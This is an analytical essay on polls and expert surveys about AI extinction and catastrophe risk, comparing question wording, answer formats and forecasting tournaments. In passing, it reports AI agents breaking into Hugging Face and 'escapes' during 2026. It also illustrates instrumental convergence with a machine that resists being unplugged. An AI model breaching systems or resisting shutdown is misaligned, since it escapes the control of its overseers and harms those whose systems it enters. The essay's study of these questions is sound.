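| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate; 22% very small or none |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
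| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
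| Russian Field/Naked Science | 3–6 November | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI could escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated, 10% unsure |

The two 73% results don't confirm each other, because Quinnipiac asked about human survival and Ipsos asked whether companies were doing enough to prevent serious harm to society, which could mean fraud or mass unemployment. Of the five American polls, only Quinnipiac's and Public First's results concern human survival.

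Public First's three highest categories add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates this result, because the 63% includes the 26% who called the risk moderate. Without them, the figure is 37%. The answers of the 17% who chose "almost certain" are also hard to interpret. These respondents may expect AI to destroy humanity, or they may be almost certain only that it *could*, which is how Landymore puts it.

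Quinnipiac's 73% depends on its wording too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports on a question about AI causing the end of humanity, a more drastic event than a threat to survival. It finds that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, as are 44% of conservatives. Both figures are well below 73%, so the share of all Americans is probably closer to half. It is therefore doubtful that YouGov's poll shows most Americans are concerned, though Quinnipiac's does.

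The Russian survey suggests that the worry isn't unique to Americans, though its question is milder, because people can call a fear justified without feeling it, and losing control of AI need not kill anyone. (The newspaper reports that more than 60% thought the fears justified, but its figures of 18% and 41% add up to 59%.) In Britain, King's College London (2026) found in April that 41% of people were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The question about fear didn't specify a danger.

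The link between age and concern seems to differ between the two countries with autumn polls. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, against 49% of those under 30. AP-NORC found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. But in a survey for the Economist in late May, YouGov (2026) found that younger American adults were slightly more likely than older ones to think AI was moving at the right pace, so the American evidence on age is mixed.

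### The options on offer

Quinnipiac University pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans who use AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents that do so. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. The 33% leaves out people who fear autonomous agents but fear human misuse more. Many people evidently have both fears, since most people in the CBS News poll worried about AI acting on its own, and even more worried about people using it to hurt others.

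Support for stopping AI varies even more with the alternatives offered. When Public First set a pause, with the argument that AI is already "good enough", against continued development, the pause won by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The Public First poll had no exact option for people who wanted slower development, and "pause" was the closest. CBS News reports that very few people want to stop AI completely. A politician could therefore cite a reputable poll to claim either that half the country wants a pause or that hardly anyone wants to stop AI.

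The preference for a slower pace is much better supported. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose either slowing down or stopping. In the Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. AP-NORC also found that a clear majority think AI is developing too fast. Its sample came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, so it is less prone than most online polls to bias from who volunteers. In YouGov's poll for the Economist, which ended on 1 June, before the summer's escapes, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents already said that AI was advancing too quickly, so this view isn't only a reaction to those events.

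Offering a neutral option can also change the results. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expect more good than harm. Gallup (2026) included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. Another 39% said more harm, so at most 9% said more good. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup about AI's effects in general, which may explain some of the difference. Still, most of the people who give the optimistic answer to a two-way question may do so only because they have no neutral option.

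Some poll questions contain a condition. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who is sure the safeguards will be excellent could agree with that. The result shows that people think safeguards are necessary, but it doesn't show how many expect the harm to happen.

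### Likely, but not the likeliest

The widest gap between polls dates from the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter. YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race, and 44% said very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). In April the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans and adjusted the answers to match the population. Only 4% picked AI from a list as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 66% thought AI was not at all likely to cause extinction within ten years.

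The answers conflict less than they seem to, because YouGov set no time limit. In the same poll, 34% of respondents thought humanity was likely to die out within 100 years from any cause. If 44% thought AI was likely to end humanity eventually, then at least 10% held that view but didn't think extinction was likely in the next century. Rethink Priorities also found that the time frame mattered. In its polling, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty.

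A second reason is that people who think AI is dangerous may consider another threat more dangerous. YouGov's respondents rated several threats separately, and 70% said that nuclear war was likely to end humanity, while 44% said the same of AI. At least 14% must therefore have called both likely. Since nuclear war and AI can't both be more likely than not to end humanity, these respondents may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean that something could well happen. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, 42% picked nuclear war, and AI came last of the five named causes, behind asteroids (9%) and pandemics (8%).

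Letting respondents choose only one cause can understate concern about AI. If everyone had ranked AI second, it would have scored zero. YouGov's version lets people choose up to three. In the American survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Across several Western countries, YouGov found that 9% to 16% included robots or AI, and 53% to 65% included nuclear war. AI may rank higher after the events of 2026.

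To check whether people were too embarrassed to admit that they expected AI to kill everyone, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their fears, or they may have overestimated everyone else's. Either way, embarrassment can't explain much of the gap between 44% and 9%.

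### Percentages and odds

Pollsters could try to avoid phrases like "somewhat likely" by asking for numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a separate survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside its 2022 tournament. When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from all causes by 2100. This was close to the estimate from the tournament's specialists. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes those specialists as more pessimistic than the superforecasters.

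In the experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, the institute then asked people from the same sample the question in another form. It first showed them ten examples of known odds, including a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

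| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from all causes | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

People who cite this experiment sometimes give odds of 1 in 15 million, the report's figure for human extinction from all causes, and sometimes 1 in 30 million, its figure for AI alone. The all-cause estimate was 750,000 times lower in the second format than in the first, and the AI estimate was 600,000 times lower. In the second format, the typical graduate thought humanity was less likely to end than a particular baby was to become president. For all causes, the change in format reduced the expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

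It is unclear whether the percentages raised the estimates or the examples lowered them. An experiment could test this by giving some people the examples in percentages and asking others for odds without them. Until then, there is no good reason to treat either column as the public's real opinion.

The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the one for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. They seem to have been fairly consistent about how much of the danger came from AI while having almost no idea how large the danger was.

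Polls measure the share of people who are concerned much better than the probability they have in mind. Readers who know the exact question can trust the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll to within a few points. Rewording a question about concern can move the result by 20 or 30 points, which matters for a headline, but a large number of people usually still say they are worried. Rewording the probability question moved the median from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, so a claim that the public puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2% mostly reflects the format of the survey.

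### How firm the concern is

People can sincerely hold an opinion they rarely think about. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. That same year, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, and about 72% said only a little or not at all. In Jain's poll three years later, more than nine in ten of the voters who said extinction from AI was likely did not include AI in their top two issues.

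Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. They may have had more urgent worries, or doubted that voting would help. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Jain's poll also took place in May and June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

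Chapman University's annual survey of American fears suggests that people can feel more strongly about AI than this, at least when a survey raises the subject. In April 2026, 51.9% of its 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, about the same share as feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill (51.8%). Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, presents this as AI's first appearance among Americans' ten greatest fears. But the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking doesn't show that the fear is new. The other AI fear in the top ten was damage to the economy (49.7%).

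Fear of extinction may partly express these more ordinary worries. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it more, and that this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. In the CBS News poll, those who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. The AP quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everyone, and said he didn't know "where it's going to land". If a pollster had asked him how concerned he was about human survival, he might well have said "somewhat". A correlation can't show which worry came first, but some of the 73% probably dislike where AI is heading and would agree with most criticisms of it.

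The best test of how firmly people hold an opinion is whether they keep it when it conflicts with something else they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, which fits their low trust in the companies' leaders. Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. These margins are large, but the answers again depend on the choice offered. Most people in the CBS News poll said America must develop AI faster than China. People apparently want AI to be both safe and ahead of China's, and put safety first only when they can't have both. None of these questions mentions a drawback that respondents would notice, such as a higher tax bill or a delayed medical treatment.

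## Which way the gap runs when both groups answer the same question

Comparing a poll of the public with a separate survey of researchers can make either group look more worried. The researchers' median was 5% or 10%. The public looks far more alarmed than researchers if we use YouGov's figure of 44%, and far calmer if we use the odds of 1 in 30 million that college graduates gave the Forecasting Research Institute.

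In both comparisons, the event, the deadline and the form of the answer differ as well as the people, so any of these could explain the gap. Finding out whether specialists and the public disagree requires asking both groups the same question, with the same definition of disaster and the same deadline. Few organisations have done this for catastrophic risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute did it in 2022 and again in 2026. In 2022 the public's answers were close to those of the AI experts. In 2026 the public was much less worried than the experts, though the question was about a far smaller disaster.

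### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They estimated the chance of disasters from each source and answered dozens of shorter-term forecasting questions.

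The tournament had four stages, in which people discussed their forecasts and written reasons with teammates and revised them. The organisers put experts and superforecasters together so each side would hear the other's arguments, and offered prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better. The public's answers come from the separate survey of 912 college graduates, who did not have teammates or months of debate. These graduates were also better educated than the public as a whole.

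| Median chance of human extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the graduates' estimate is much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. The widest gap is between the AI experts and the superforecasters, though a journalist might call either group experts. That gap is even wider for 2030, when the AI experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters'.

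The graduates' 2% depends heavily on the answer format, since it fell almost to zero when they answered in odds. The experts' 3% has not been tested this way. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges that nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

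The experts' 3% also comes from only 29 AI experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

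Answers varied far more within each group than the medians differed between groups. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', so a person's group was a poor guide to their estimate.

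### Scoring a forecast for 2100

The organisers wanted to pay participants for accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the others would say, and those whose predictions were closest earned more.

Suppose a biologist thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 10%. She guesses that the median superforecaster will say 1% and the median AI expert 4%. The real medians are 0.38% and 3%, so she scores better than a teammate who guessed 8% for both. Neither has shown any knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone. The hope is that predicting what other careful people will conclude requires her to work out which arguments are strong enough to convince them. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether the skill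 extends over several decades.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

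People often assume that others think as they do, and half the superforecasters had answered below 0.38%. Someone with a low estimate who made that assumption would have scored well without any special insight, while someone at 20% who made it would have scored badly. The scores therefore don't establish that the better judges think the danger is small. If most of the participants were wrong about AI, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for predicting the wrong answer.

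The format may be one reason why so few participants changed their minds. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments from teammates, most of them anonymous. By the time the comments came, he had forgotten his reasoning. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the worried experts and sceptics who later spent eight weeks focused only on AI, with video calls, ended almost as far apart as they began.

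### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The public group has about 1,400 members, many of whom were keen participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the American population.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

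On this question the public is clearly the least alarmed. The experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event happened, there was an even chance of it coming by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 31% for the experts by that date and 35% for the superforecasters, so the specialists expect by 2035 about what the public expects by 2050. (The product of two medians is only an approximation.)

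An event on this scale could happen without an AI pursuing goals of its own. The forecasters most often imagined cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A faulty update that cut the power to several hospitals for a night could kill 50 people. Engineers may know more ways for this to happen than the public does. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the public's figure may have risen since.

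The Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates of the chance that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, both in the real world and in two imagined ones. In the slow world, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid world, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates for the real world, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters'.

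| Median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, with no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts thought a catastrophe this century would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

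That disagreement may explain why the superforecasters were more worried than the experts about an event that kills 50 people, but only about half as worried about one that kills 800 million. Their answers are consistent if they expect accidents to be common and people to learn from them. Which group is more worried therefore depends on how many deaths the question specifies. The public's lower figure for the smaller event may not carry over to the larger one, particularly since the graduates of 2022 were close to the experts on extinction.

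The tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe, which allows a rough comparison over time. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026, so their estimate barely changed over four years of fast progress in AI. The AI experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. The panel has different members from the tournament's small group of AI experts, which is enough to explain the fall, though experts may have become less worried.

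Respondents can also read the same question differently. In the rapid world, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, they might attribute the deaths to AI, while a colleague with the same fears might attribute them to nuclear weapons.

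*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a worse problem in an earlier wave. The institute had reported the experts' answers as their probability of rapid AI progress, but the experts had estimated what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 30%. Such predictions are useful for scoring, but they are not probabilities of the event itself. The institute corrected its report.

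### More benefit and more harm

Other surveys seem to show the opposite gap. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a paired survey of AI experts and American adults, in which the experts were far more hopeful about what AI would do for jobs, the economy and daily life. A reader who saw only Pew's results would conclude that the public is more worried than the experts, rather than complacent as the 62% and the 35% alone would suggest.

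The two results are compatible. In 1900, someone who expected every household to own a car would have forecast faster deliveries and more road deaths than a neighbour who thought the car was a fad. Expecting more cars would have made her both more hopeful and more worried than the neighbour.

The institute's panel offers some evidence that the same relation between specialists and the public holds for AI. In an earlier wave, members forecast when AI would reach a milestone on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The groups fall in the same order on a major harm, which superforecasters expect most and the public least. With only three groups, the match could be a coincidence, but it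 is consistent with the idea that people who foresee more powerful AI also foresee more accidents.

The specialists also expect greater benefits if progress is faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in the tenth wave thought rapid progress would bring more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The same panel thinks rapid progress would multiply the risk of catastrophe. Medians can't show whether the same individuals hold both views, but many researchers evidently do, since nearly half the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

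Experts' optimism about jobs therefore doesn't show that they think AI is safe, and the public's pessimism about jobs doesn't show that people expect a disaster.

### Is the public missing something?

One explanation for the gap is that specialists know things the public doesn't, and forecasts that can be checked provide decent evidence for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both did much better than the educated public on the tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. The public's later date for the software milestone also suggests that many people haven't noticed how fast AI is improving. If they had, their figure would probably be higher than 35%.

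For extinction, though, it's hard to say which way better information would move people. The graduates' 2% lay between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a graduate who wanted to defer to better-informed people would have had to choose between the two groups. Graduates who were more accurate on the short-range questions tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. That could mean good judgement lowers the estimate, or only that careless respondents give high numbers to everything.

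It's also debatable whether this kind of knowledge exists. Arvind Narayanan advises the institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable. Yet in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor still object to probabilities of existential risk. Their objection has much less force against the 62%, because investigators can count the deaths in a hospital blackout and trace the cause, and forecasters will find out by 2050 whether they were right.

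There is good reason to trust the specialists on accidents in the next decade or two, but much less reason to trust them on extinction by 2100. The public's estimates of the accident risk are well below the specialists' estimates. Its estimate of the extinction risk was already close to that of one group of specialists and well above that of the other.

### How likely, and how acceptable

People can also differ over a risk without disagreeing about any fact. From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked laypeople and specialists to rate the riskiness of activities and technologies. The specialists' ratings roughly followed the number of deaths each caused in a year. The laypeople's ratings also rose with dread and with the sense that the people exposed had no choice or control. In the best-known case, laypeople rated nuclear power among the most dangerous items on the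 list, even though they estimated that it killed very few people in an ordinary year, because they were thinking of a year with a disastrous accident.

Similarly, people can give a lower probability of harm from AI than experts do and still be more opposed to it. Most of them didn't choose to have companies build it, can't opt out of its effects and don't know how to switch it off. A researcher at an AI laboratory is paid to build it, uses it all day and can at least imagine fixing it.

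Suppose an engineer and a shopkeeper live beside a chemical works and agree that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly leak each year. The engineer accepts the risk because she works there, earns a good salary and knows where the shut-off valve is. The shopkeeper gets no benefit from the works and wants it closed. They disagree about who should bear the risk and what those people should get in return, so a better estimate of the risk would not settle their argument unless it came out much higher or lower.

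Dread is a reasonable ground for objecting to a risk, since a disaster that ends everything is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. But dread is not evidence of how likely the disaster is. If fear led the shopkeeper to believe that the works would probably explode by Christmas, the engineer could fairly tell him he was mistaken.

Values and circumstances may also affect which harms people notice. A survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found that 55% of American adults and 43% of technology experts expected AI's effect on job opportunities by 2040 to be more negative than positive. Experts were more pessimistic about wealth inequality, with 70% expecting a mostly negative effect, compared with 37% of the public. The two groups answered similar but not identical questions, and the experts were not a scientific sample, so the exact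 gaps mean little. But the results are evidence against a simple division between experts who are optimistic about AI's social effects and a public that is not.

A survey could separate the two explanations by asking each person how likely disaster is and the highest chance they would accept. If the public put the chance at 2% and would accept 0.01%, while researchers put it at 5% and would accept 10%, teaching the public what researchers know would increase its opposition.

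The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of each, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was eight times less likely than the AI experts did. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters at the end of the tournament put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

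## Why those who warn are a minority

Specialists are a tiny share of the population in every subject, so it means little that most people have never studied the risks of AI. Very few people can test whether tap water is safe, for example, and everyone else takes their word for it. But the people who work on catastrophic risk, or warn about it publicly, are also a small minority within AI research, so it matters whether the other researchers have examined the risk. If three chemists said a town's water was poisonous and the other hundred said nothing, the townspeople would want to know whether the hundred had tested it.

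Most AI researchers don't warn publicly about existential risk from AI, which is odd because most of those who answer surveys don't think the risk is negligible. Few of them work on preventing it either.

### Counting papers and people

The most recent count of papers, *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). "Safety" here means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, not on the ordinary reliability of narrower ones. A similar count of three of the same conferences found 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for 2026, though the last of the three had not yet met when the 2026 figure was calculated.

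Most of these papers are not directly about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of those in Silva's count concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about scheming by AI systems, keeping control of them, testing them for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. The count of three conferences puts 101 of 2,328 papers in the same four categories, so the figure depends heavily on who sorts the papers and which years they include.

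Both figures probably understate the interest in catastrophe. A researcher may study the inside of a model because she fears extinction, without saying so in the abstract. Many safety researchers also bypass conferences, because even a fast one takes about three months to publish their work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But even when ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted everything "in the ballpark" of safety, the total was only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023.

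People are harder to count than papers. A 2025 tally of 115 organisations came to about 600 people working full time on technical safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The compiler relied on the organisations' websites and often had to guess how many staff worked on safety. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the UCL survey, found 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted online since 2020. The 600 would be less than half a percent of them, but the true share is higher, because the tally misses academics who study safety in ordinary departments and many of the 165,226 only occasionally do AI research.

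The columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of safety staff at AI laboratories for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that she found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. She put the number at OpenAI at about 200, whereas the 2025 tally has 25. OpenAI may have hired more people since then, but the two counts are probably also based on different definitions of safety work.

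A small group can still be influential. Silva complains that safety has become the dominant way of assessing AI, at the expense of research on discrimination and other present harms. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

### Have the others heard the arguments?

One possible reason most AI researchers aren't worried is that they don't know the arguments for worrying. Severin Field examined this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. He also included doctoral students, some of his own LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample.

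Field asked how well people knew various technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. A machine whose only task is to keep a warehouse stocked can't do it if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. The abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. But in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

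Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster tended to see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together, so researchers don't necessarily divide neatly into two camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract) and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, just as an aircraft engineer can take crashes seriously and still think that films exaggerate them.

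People who knew the safety terms were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

This apparently large difference is based on very few people. About 25 respondents knew the term, and about four of them (15%) thought AI would be easy to turn off. Suppose the 25 included all ten or so of the safety researchers, none of whom thought so. Then four of the other 15 did, compared with six if they had answered like everyone else. Without the safety researchers, the gap could be only two answers.

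Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read a randomly chosen text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on respondents' opinions. But each text took less than five minutes to read, and because only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per text, it could have detected only a large effect.

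Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Other findings give reason to doubt that this is the main explanation. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject as among its whole sample. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the sceptics could summarise their opponents' case well but still weren't persuaded, though most of them were superforecasters rather than AI researchers. A sceptic could also make the same argument about the most concerned people in Field's sample, who knew slightly less than the others about machine learning.

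A talk at Harvard in March 2026 provides some evidence that arguments can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could kill everyone and a moderator raise objections. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, most of the audience were not AI researchers, and there was no control group. Soares also co-wrote the study, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him right after his talk.

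Among people who chose to attend the talk on existential risk, those who knew the subject well were no more worried beforehand than the newcomers.

### People who were already worried

People who are already worried about AI may be more likely to go into safety research. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit for leaders in existential security surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

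Self-selection alone can produce a gap this large, so the gap doesn't show that people fear the danger more when they know more about it. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hold the views in the table, and that the more worried ones are more likely to move into safety work.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who move into safety | Number who move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |
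| 5% | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 30% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The median is 5% among all 1,000 and 30% among the 35 who move, even though nobody in the example has learned anything or changed their mind.

One critic complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and had then given them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Some guests also read "disempowerment" narrowly, excluding futures in which human values still shape what happens. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

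Self-selection affects the majority too. A student who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to make a career of building it. This may lower the average risk estimate among AI researchers in general, so neither group's median shows what an unselected group of equally knowledgeable people would say. Self-selection also doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, because if the danger is real, the people who noticed it first would also have been the first to work on it.

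### Careers, money and ridicule

Unfamiliarity and self-selection affect who is worried. Careers and reputations affect what worried people do about it. Some staff at AI laboratories are building the technology even though they think it might kill everyone, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spoken to them off the record. They would count as concerned in an anonymous survey but would not appear on a list of people who warn the public or work on safety.

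Ridicule used to be a strong reason to keep quiet. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed research on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student who needs a reference from a sceptical professor has little to gain from raising the subject.

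Employers can also discourage people from warning. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers for unflattering implications. He said people avoided projects they expected the company to block, and that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. This is one person's account of one company, but it fits with the fact that nearly a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day did so anonymously.

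However, there are also incentives to warn about existential risk. Over about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which created a supply of trained people for laboratories, universities and government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Fear of ridicule is therefore a much better explanation for why so few people gave warnings in 2015 than for why those who do are still a minority in 2026.

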